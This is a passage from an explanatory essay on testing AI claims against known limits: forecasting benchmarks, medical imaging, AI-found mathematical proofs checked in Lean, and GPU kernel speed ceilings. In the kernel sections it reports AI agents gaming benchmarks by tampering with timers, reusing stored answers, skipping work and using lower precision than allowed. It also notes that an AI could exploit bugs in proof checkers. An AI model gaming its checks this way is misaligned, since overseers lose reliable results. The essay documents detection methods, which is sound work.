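Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes most of these problems. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) built the ForecastBench benchmark on this principle. Half of its questions come from prediction sites and half from data series such as share prices and conflict statistics. The human standard is the median forecast of 39 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

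*How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a worse Brier score than superforecasters (0.101 against 0.081). In July 2026, the institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. It ranked a system from Cassi AI first among them, and above the superforecasters on market questions. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives overall scores of 68.8 for the best AI systems and 68.9 for superforecasters, on an index where 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50.

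Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions only once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. The humans and the current systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute itself says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

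A system can also match experts without beating the market odds. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, compared 527 entries with the market prices on the same questions. ForecastBench supplies a price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system can do well by repeating it. Even so, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 on the index without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

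Cassi AI's best entry and the superforecasters beat the market price in separate tests without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, which makes the uncorrected results more credible. But the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions. Some of the prices come from sites where people don't bet real money, which makes them a weaker ceiling than odds from a large betting market.

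The market's Brier score was about 0.077, far below the 0.24 expected for games priced at 60%. Half of the questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and an event with a 5% chance has an expected score of only 0.0475. A low Brier score can therefore mean that the questions were easy, so forecasts have to be compared with the market price question by question.

Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison with people. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions, and the professionals' forecasts stay hidden so that the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026 there were 99 shared questions. Metaculus had chosen the bot team by its results on other questions, so luck on the shared ones could not affect the choice. For an event that happens, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so zero is a tie. *FutureEval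 Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give these averages:

| Season | Bot team's score |
| --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened. By summer 2026 their advantage was about 0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). The four best individual forecasters that summer were still human.

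De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to both humans and bots. De Neufville works with one of the bot companies and says such results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. The Metaculus results are better evidence that AI equals the best humans than that it beats them.

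### What would show a gain over the odds

Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because human performance is already near the limit set by chance. Parity would fit their prediction, but a system that was still improving would also reach parity before surpassing people. De Neufville thinks the bots are not near their ceiling, since some still fail to read web pages that people can read. The bots also have access to more information than people in practice. One bot worked through election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, which few human forecasters would have done.

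Forecasters have probably been well below the ceiling when predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, which it then did. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but he describes forecasters underestimating progress year after year, and a better forecaster could correct for such a consistent error.

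In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of a forecasting company says that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If all the odds were fair, a bettor who added no money would have at most a 1 in K chance of ever multiplying the stake by K, whatever the strategy, and here K is about 57,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any one bettor chosen in advance, but Kalshi has many customers, and we mostly hear from the winners. The founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because his AI had already taken the easiest profits and others were now competing for them. His account is consistent with a real but limited advantage, though confirming it would require complete account records.

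Such profits are compatible with the finding that no ForecastBench entry clearly beats the market, because a bettor can choose which markets to enter, while the benchmark averages over all of them. Suppose an AI agrees with the price on 95% of questions, and on the rest it correctly estimates a 70% chance where the price implies 60%. Its average Brier score improves by only 0.0005, which no current leaderboard could detect, but bets on those questions earn 17% on average before fees. A heavily traded market may have no such errors. Harford reports that AI did no better and no worse than the market on interest rate decisions.

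A modest gain over the odds is therefore plausible now, especially in small markets that few people study. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing for it by trading live for profit and reporting the results by topic and by how far ahead the forecasts were made. A convincing record would list every bet with its time, price and fees. For contracts bought at 60 cents, a true success rate of 70% would be three standard errors above the price after about 220 independent bets, while a rate of 62% would need about 5,400. Bets that all depend on the same election are not independent, so the record also has to cover several separate periods.

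## Human experts as a limit, and AI results that passed it

Many tasks have no odds or market prices to compare a model with, so investigators compare it with human experts. Expert performance is a weak limit, because a model can legitimately beat it by a wide margin. If the best radiologists get 85% of scans right, a program's score of 97% looks suspicious but may be real.

### Measuring experts

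Researchers measure expert accuracy by giving experts and the model the same items and marking both against the same answer key. They measure agreement by counting how often two experts give the same answer. Because some of that agreement is luck, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the formula for excess agreement with wrong labels. If two radiologists each call 80% of scans normal, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

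A machine can score higher than the rate at which human experts agree with each other, so that rate is not a ceiling. Suppose two experts each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. If the first expert's answers serve as the key, the second expert scores 82%, but a machine that is always right scores 90%. If the key is entirely correct, the same machine scores 100%.

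A panel's majority vote can also be more accurate than any of its members. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With nine such experts, it is right 98% of the time. A model trained on labels from many experts can also become more accurate than each of them, because their random errors tend to cancel out. Shared mistakes don't cancel out, so real panels gain less than this.

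Experts may also use less information than the input contains. The Bayes error depends on everything in a scan, while a doctor looks for the signs that her training covered. And the labels may come from a later biopsy or death certificate instead of anyone's opinion. A model trained on such labels gets feedback that doctors may never have had, on thousands of cases, so it can learn signs that they don't know about.

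### AlphaFold at CASP14

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. CASP, a contest held every two years, asks teams to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues describe it as doubly blind. The teams don't know the shapes, which laboratories have measured but not published or are about to measure, and the assessors don't know which team made which prediction. The main score, GDT, averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. Scientists informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

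DeepMind (2020) reported that its program AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 at the 14th CASP contest, and 87.0 on the hardest proteins. The best teams had scored around 40 on the hardest proteins for about a decade, until the first version of AlphaFold got just under 60 in 2018. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, wrote that the 2018 result was faster than normal but still within the usual expectations of academic progress. The 2020 result exceeded those expectations, and CASP announced that AI had found a solution to the challenge.

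The score was so high that the organisers worried DeepMind was somehow cheating, Service (2020) wrote in *The game has changed*, a report for Science. Ordinary contamination was unlikely because the shapes were unpublished and so couldn't be in the training data, but a laboratory that knew an answer might have leaked it.

Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, ruled out that possibility by including a protein whose structure nobody knew. It sits in the cell membrane of an archaeon, a single-celled microbe, and his laboratory had been trying to solve it for ten years. The laboratory had X-ray data from crystals of the protein, but such data contain only part of the information needed to reconstruct a structure. A good enough guess at the structure can supply the rest, and the guess can then be checked against the data. With AlphaFold's prediction, the laboratory fitted its data in half an hour.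 "They could not possibly have cheated on this," Lupas told Science. ZME Science (2020) also quotes him crediting AlphaFold with solving the structure.

One protein can't establish an average score of 92, but the contest had already measured that. The extra protein ruled out a leaked answer, the one remaining way to get a high score that would have looked innocent. AlphaFold had not solved the prediction problem in every respect, though. On their blog, Blopig, protein researchers at Oxford calculated a different measure of error, the root-mean-square deviation, and found that 36% of AlphaFold's predictions were within 2 ångströms and 86% within 5. This measure squares the errors, so one badly placed segment can give an otherwise accurate prediction a poor result.

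### Sex from the retina and race from X-rays

Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a model to predict the risk of heart disease from photographs of the back of the eye, using data from 284,335 patients. The model could also tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors hadn't known that these photographs reveal a patient's sex, so a reader who took their performance as the ceiling would have put it at 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

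The model performed equally well on two groups of test patients, one of 12,026 people and one of 999. But its training data included photographs from the same two sources, so a stricter test would use patients from a new clinic. Korot and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained another model on British volunteers and tested it on 252 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, still far higher than chance would explain with 252 photographs. The signal was real, but the score from the original source overstated how well the model would do elsewhere.

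In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari and colleagues (2023) then looked for the features the models were using. They drew up 14 possible differences between male and female eyes, tested them on new photographs, and confirmed five on a further set. For instance, the blood vessels in male eyes were longer and had more branches. The 26 ophthalmologists they tested had at first scored 50%, no better than chance, because nobody had ever had a reason to learn the task. Their accuracy rose significantly after they were shown these features.

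Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Their models predicted patients' self-reported race, which radiologists can't see in an X-ray. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

The researchers tested, one at a time, shortcuts that could let a model predict race, such as one group of patients being heavier or having more of a certain disease. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses and breast density gave 0.61 each, so none came close to explaining the result. The models also worked on images the researchers had filtered until people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

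The tests on outside hospitals showed that the models could predict recorded race, but the cause is less clear than for the retina. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical differences in how hospitals take and process the images account for some of the signal. A model that relies on those differences is still predicting race from the image, but its prediction depends partly on the hospital's imaging practices as well as on the patient's body. Other surprising medical results have proved false, so an investigator needs tests like these before believing a similar claim.

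### Conjectured limits in mathematics

A proved limit can be close to conclusive, but mathematicians and computer scientists also rely on limits that nobody has proved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the most trusted of these until October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Cleverer algorithms need far fewer, but under the hypothesis every algorithm must take at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest cases, for some constant δ above zero.

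OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent grows more slowly than n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal model had found the core algorithm without human input. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support. Someone who used the hypothesis as a ceiling in September to dismiss a claimed algorithm would have raised a false alarm.

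Experts were wrong in the other direction about matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected its true value to be 2. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that it is 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of operations from about 3 billion to 1 billion. The proof also shows that no method can reach 2, so the AI both beat the human record and established a stricter ceiling than experts had expected.

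The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In early October OpenAI released a proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing region. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Another number theorist, Frank Calegari, said no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a proof of the full hypothesis.

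djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Anyone who had used the historical rate as a limit would have expected less than one. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI systems were not just picking off conjectures that happened to be false.

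### Signs that a breakthrough is wrong

Experts can't read every claimed proof, so they decide which ones deserve attention. Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, described his own method in 2008, after people asked him about a preprint on a famous problem in computer science. He asks whether a paper crosses his "plausibility threshold". Several of his signs concern competence. The authors may misunderstand the question, for example, or contradict a known impossibility result without mentioning it. Others concern how the paper looks, and correct results from 2026 set off some of those:

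| Sign from 2008 | A correct result from 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The approach seems to prove something much stronger | The algorithm for 3-SAT also undermined many other hardness results |
| The paper presents no new idea before the technicalities | The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of code with no readable explanation |
| The paper doesn't build on earlier research | The Riemann code depends directly only on a standard library |
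| The techniques seem too weak for the problem | The 7/8 paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible |

Aaronson had warned that a paper could fail some of his ten tests, particularly the last five, and still be right, or pass them all and be wrong. His first sign of a wrong paper was that its authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics, but he already knew of two exceptions, the physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Lov Grover. A commenter added a third, the topologist Cliff Taubes.

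The signs worked because the base rate of correct claims was low. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved it every year and almost all are wrong. Until November, a rule that rejected every such paper unread would have been right nearly every time. The signs also assume that wrong papers look different from right ones, as they tend to when people write them. But an AI system can produce fluent, well-referenced mathematics with a fatal error, or a correct proof that no human would have written. By October 2026, Aaronson himself was describing the flood of AI proofs as a genuine advance. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of new things with them.

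### What a machine-checked proof settles

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof spells out every step in terms of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer checks the steps because there are too many to check by hand. In 1998, Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the human referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014.

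Lean is a programming language for such proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones, regardless of who wrote the proof or how implausible it looks. People used Lean this way before AI could write long proofs. In 2021, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a complicated proof of his own, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

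"Checked in Lean" can still mean several things. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, set out four questions to ask in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within about a day of the announcement:

1. **Is the formal statement correct?** The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
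2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

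*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so the code had not assumed the conclusion. The 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out an altered definition of the zeta function.

The fourth question became more pressing in 2026. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. A model might in principle exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an AI agent try this unless told to. He had nevertheless just written con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. Con-leche was one of the checkers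 that accepted the Riemann proof. The volunteers also checked an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

The machine check doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the code runs to 17 million lines, which is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. No referee could have judged this proof by reading it, so without the machine check, probably nobody would have believed it.

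The first and third questions matter most for the 722 papers, on 372 open problems, that OpenAI released on October 6. According to a count by Buzzard that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, about 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for around 38 of these the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. A reader who assumed that it did would have been wrong about 13% of the time. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only an intermediate result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

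Papers without a formal proof still depend on human checking. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs within days of the release, which they consider normal for research mathematics. According to Buzzard, the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, and the withdrawals were due to a sign error.

### The Erdős claim of October 2025

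A year earlier, OpenAI had announced a mathematical breakthrough after GPT-5 found papers that already contained the solutions. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand conjectures, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom calling the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

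Lean would not have caught this mistake, because the solutions were correct but not new, and checking whether a solution is new requires a literature search. Earlier cases on the site also provided a base rate. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems there changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years before. An old solution to a minor Erdős problem can easily go unnoticed, which could not happen with a famous problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

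The model had still done something useful, since a forgotten solution written in different terminology can be hard to find. Olson (2025) was harsher, writing in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. Neither view was a good basis for predicting later results. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem of Erdős's.

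Bloom later helped design a fairer test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI models $300 each per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean, without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Fixing the list in advance prevents developers from reporting only successes. This matters a great deal for claims about how often a model can find a proof, though it doesn't affect whether a given proof is valid. Leech and colleagues put OpenAI's October release at 372 problems out of about 4,000 attempted, or 9%. OpenAI described only 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which lowers the rate to about 6%.

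Adamczewski and Bloom say their design doesn't deal with contamination. A model might repeat a solution that Bloom has overlooked, or combine known results in a way that counts as legitimate research, and it can be hard to tell where a given proof falls between the two.

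## Limits set by computer hardware

The speed of a computer program has a ceiling that doesn't depend on how good earlier programs were. A chip can do only so many operations per second, and its memory can deliver only so many bytes per second. The roofline model combines the two rates:

shortest possible time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The limit is the longer of the two times, not their sum, because a chip can calculate while it fetches data.

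*KernelBench v0.1*, Stanford Scaling Intelligence's update to a benchmark of AI-written chip code, gives the example of a program that multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an H100, an NVIDIA chip widely used for AI. Each entry of the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the product takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, operations. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.139 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 101 megabytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at the chip's 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, so the limit is 0.139 milliseconds.

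| Claimed time | Implied operations per second | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 ms | 687 trillion | possible |
| 0.15 ms | 916 trillion | possible, but at 93% of the chip's peak |
| 0.10 ms | 1,374 trillion | impossible with 16-bit numbers and the usual method |
| 0.01 ms | 13,744 trillion | impossible, and too short even to move the data |

The Stanford group advises looking more closely even at times that are barely within the limit, because the calculation assumes that the chip never waits. That advice suits arithmetic-heavy work better than work limited by memory. For example, adding the two matrices moves as much data as multiplying them but takes only 17 million operations, so memory limits the speed. *TileMaxSim* (2026) compares three independently written programs for a memory-limited task in document search, and all came within 6% of the H100's peak bandwidth.

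The limit depends on the chip. *CUDABench* (2026) lists a peak of 37.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second for the older NVIDIA A40, so the same matrix product in 32-bit arithmetic would take at least 3.7 ms on that chip.

A minimum running time also limits the possible speedup. If existing software multiplies the matrices in 0.20 ms and the minimum is 0.139 ms, any claimed speedup above 0.20/0.139, or 1.44×, must be wrong.

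### Sakana AI's hundredfold speedups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and improve kernels, programs that each run one operation on a graphics chip. CUDA is NVIDIA's system for writing kernels. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch, the standard software for running neural networks. The original paper, by Lange and others at Sakana, described its archive of programs as a "verified" dataset.

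Sakana had released the programs, so outsiders could test them. *Sakana walks back claims*, Kowatek's repost of a TechCrunch report, describes how users of X soon found that the code did not produce the announced speedup. One of them measured a threefold slowdown instead. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, attributed the discrepancy to a subtle bug in Sakana's code.

The evaluation was flawed. In some cases a program could pass the correctness check without doing the computation, which made it very fast. The system searched for the highest-scoring programs, so it found these and kept them. Sakana acknowledged this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. It apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised to revise the paper. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha expected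 the true gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", a speedup of 1.1× to 2×.

Later work supports that estimate. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from Sakana, reports results for a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when tasks with exploitable flaws were excluded. Some programs had shown false speedups of 50× to 120×.

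In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) re-examined Sakana's original archive of about 30,000 programs. For each of 59 tasks, they took the fastest program listed as correct and had a language model review the code, moving on to the next fastest if the model rejected it. They found acceptable programs for 52 tasks, with an average speedup of 1.13×. They used Sakana's timings and did not rerun the programs, so any errors in those timings would carry over to this average.

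An average roofline limit would not have been enough to expose the problem in advance. Hari and colleagues calculated that on their 59 tasks, programs running exactly at the H100's 16-bit limit would on average be 7.46× faster than PyTorch. A speedup of 100× on a typical task would therefore far exceed the limit. But Sakana had claimed 100× only for its best cases, and the limit can be much higher for a task that PyTorch handles badly. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published by an Amazon team in November 2026, reported a speedup of 1,062× on one task, with a program that the benchmark's official site had timed and marked correct. A large speedup is only a reason to calculate the limit for that task, which requires little more than the input sizes and the chip's data sheet.

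### Benchmarks that score against the limit

Engineers at NVIDIA call the limit the "speed of light", and the company has built a benchmark around it. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 tasks from 124 AI models and calculated the shortest possible time for each on NVIDIA's newer B200 chip. If L is that limit, B is the time of an already optimised PyTorch program and T is the time of the new kernel, then

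score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

A kernel that matches the speed of the PyTorch program scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. If the PyTorch program takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 60 microseconds scores 0.83. One that takes 40 would score 1.25, which should be impossible. Lin and colleagues treat such a result as an "audit signal" and check both the kernel and the calculated limit. Qu and colleagues infer from their own results that the public site caps scores at 1. If so, readers need the running time to spot an impossible result.

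While testing the benchmark with their own AI agents, Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculating at lower precision than the task allowed | 259 | 6.4% |
| Tampering with the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reusing a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% |
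| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

These rejections came from checks during the run and from a language model that read the code. The share of submissions that beat the speed limit is probably much smaller than 14.5%. Hari and colleagues flagged any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than the limit, and found that this check seldom fired because most cheating kernels were too slow to trigger it. Suppose the limit is 0.1 ms and a legitimate kernel takes 0.4 ms. A kernel that skips half the work may take 0.2 ms, which doubles the reported speed but is still only half as fast as the limit allows.

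Cheating that stays under the limit can still distort results badly. In one of Hari and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 had 40 attempts at each of the 59 tasks, and the full set of checks excluded 306 attempts. Without those checks, the average speedup would have been 5.34× instead of 2.85×. Some of the excluded programs were correct but called existing PyTorch functions, which the researchers did not count as writing a kernel. Telling the model not to cheat could not replace the checks, because when the researchers added such instructions for GPT-5-mini, the number of cheating attempts fell in two of four set-ups and rose in the other two.

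Comparing a kernel's speed with the hardware limit also can't show that the kernel is slightly wrong. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) applies stricter tests to 2,638 AI-written kernels. KernelBench's original check accepts 2,472 of them, but 1,487 of those fail the stricter tests, for instance by returning an invalid number when an input is large. *MetaKernelBench* (2026) likewise rejects 42 programs that had passed its automatic verifier. Qu and colleagues found a kernel that passed every official test at 1.62× the baseline speed but failed on extreme inputs. They replaced it with one that ran at 0.48× the baseline speed.

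Genuine speedups used to be small. In *KernelBenchX*, published in May 2026, 46.6% of the correct kernels were slower than ordinary PyTorch, and the median speedup was almost exactly 1×. In April, *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, a joint team from NVIDIA and the software company Cursor) reported an average speedup of 1.38× on SOL-ExecBench. The team invalidated any result beyond what a B200 GPU can support. By November, Qu and colleagues had reached 4.40× on 209 of the same 235 tasks.

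The hardware limit gives no reason to flag the November result, although anyone who had treated the April record as a ceiling would have flagged it. According to the benchmark's own figures, a perfect kernel would reach about 10× the baseline on the two largest groups of tasks, where Qu and colleagues reached 4.04× and 3.62×. For tasks with low-precision numbers, the limit is about 38×, and they reached 9.19×.

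### How the limit can be wrong

The figure of 137 billion operations for the matrix product assumes the standard method of multiplying matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply them in blocks using seven block products instead of eight. Applying his method once removes almost an eighth of the operations and lowers the limit from 0.139 ms to about 0.12 ms. The exponent of 9/4 proved in 2026 allows much larger savings on enormous matrices, but not necessarily at this size. The memory limit is safer because every method has to read the inputs and write the result.

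Sometimes a program can legitimately skip nearly all of the work. One KernelBench task multiplies two matrices, reduces each row of the result to a single number, and then subtracts that number's average from it. The average of one number is the number itself, so the answer is always zero. A kernel that just writes zeros is correct for every input and runs far faster than a limit based on the full calculation would allow. Hari and colleagues dropped the task, though they conceded that the shortcut is arguably a valid optimisation. It can't be distinguished from a faked result by running time alone. The software that calculates SOL-ExecBench's limits also fails to account for legitimate shortcuts on repeated or highly structured data, because it uses the sizes of the inputs but not their values.

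The peak rate depends on numerical precision. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, which lowers the minimum time for the matrix product to 0.07 ms. The claimed time of 0.10 ms, impossible at 16-bit precision, is therefore possible at 8-bit. The rules determine whether using lower precision counts as cheating. SOL-ExecBench allows it if the inputs and outputs keep their required format and the answer stays within a tight tolerance. The investigator should therefore use the peak rate for the lowest precision that the rules allow, as Hari and colleagues did when they checked 32-bit tasks against a 16-bit limit.

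A speedup claim also needs a fair baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) lets PyTorch use a faster, less precise number format too and tightens the correctness checks. With these changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup falls from 1.43× to 0.88×, which means its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch.

Data left over from an earlier run can make a program seem to beat the memory limit. Chips keep recently used data in a small, fast cache, so when a benchmark runs the same program many times, part of the input may already be there. The H100's cache holds 50 megabytes, about half of the data in the matrix example, so leftover data could cut the memory limit from 0.03 ms to about 0.015 ms. The claimed 0.01 ms would still be impossible. SOL-ExecBench clears the cache before every timed run and supplies fresh copies of the inputs.

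The chip may also run faster than the investigator assumed. SOL-ExecBench fixes the B200's clock at 1,500 MHz, but Qu and colleagues let their chips run at up to about 1,965 MHz. At that speed, a kernel limited by arithmetic could finish in 24% less time than the official limit, which would trigger a check with a 10% margin. In practice, Qu and colleagues' local timings were about 1.19× faster than those from the SOL-ExecBench site.

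Some investigators replace the theoretical bandwidth with an "achievable" figure measured by a small test program. That figure is only the highest bandwidth the test reached, and other code can exceed it. *TileMaxSim* describes a real kernel that did so, moving 3,147 gigabytes per second, or 94% of the H100's theoretical peak.

Finally, the timer may be wrong. If it stops before the chip has finished, an ordinary kernel can appear to break the limit. If it overstates the running time, it can hide a false result. The profiling tool used for *TileMaxSim* overstated times by a factor of about 1.6, so a reported 0.20 ms could really be 0.125 ms, which is below the limit for the matrix product. Very short tasks are hard to time because starting a kernel can take longer than running it. Dozens of the original KernelBench tasks finished within microseconds on an H100, so the Stanford group enlarged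 them to last between 1 and 15 ms. One task went from 0.013 ms to about 7 ms.

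## Screening hedge funds for returns that are too good

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. Chip makers publish the peak speed of their chips, but hedge funds rarely disclose how they trade, and outsiders usually see only their monthly returns. Bernard Madoff's investors also had documents describing his strategy, so anyone could estimate how much it could earn. In December 2008 he confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, which pays investors with their own or later investors' money instead of profits.

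### The strategy Madoff described

Madoff called his strategy "split-strike conversion". Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, explain that this was a marketing name for a common strategy called a collar. Fairfield Sentry, one of the "feeder funds" that passed investors' money to Madoff, described three steps:

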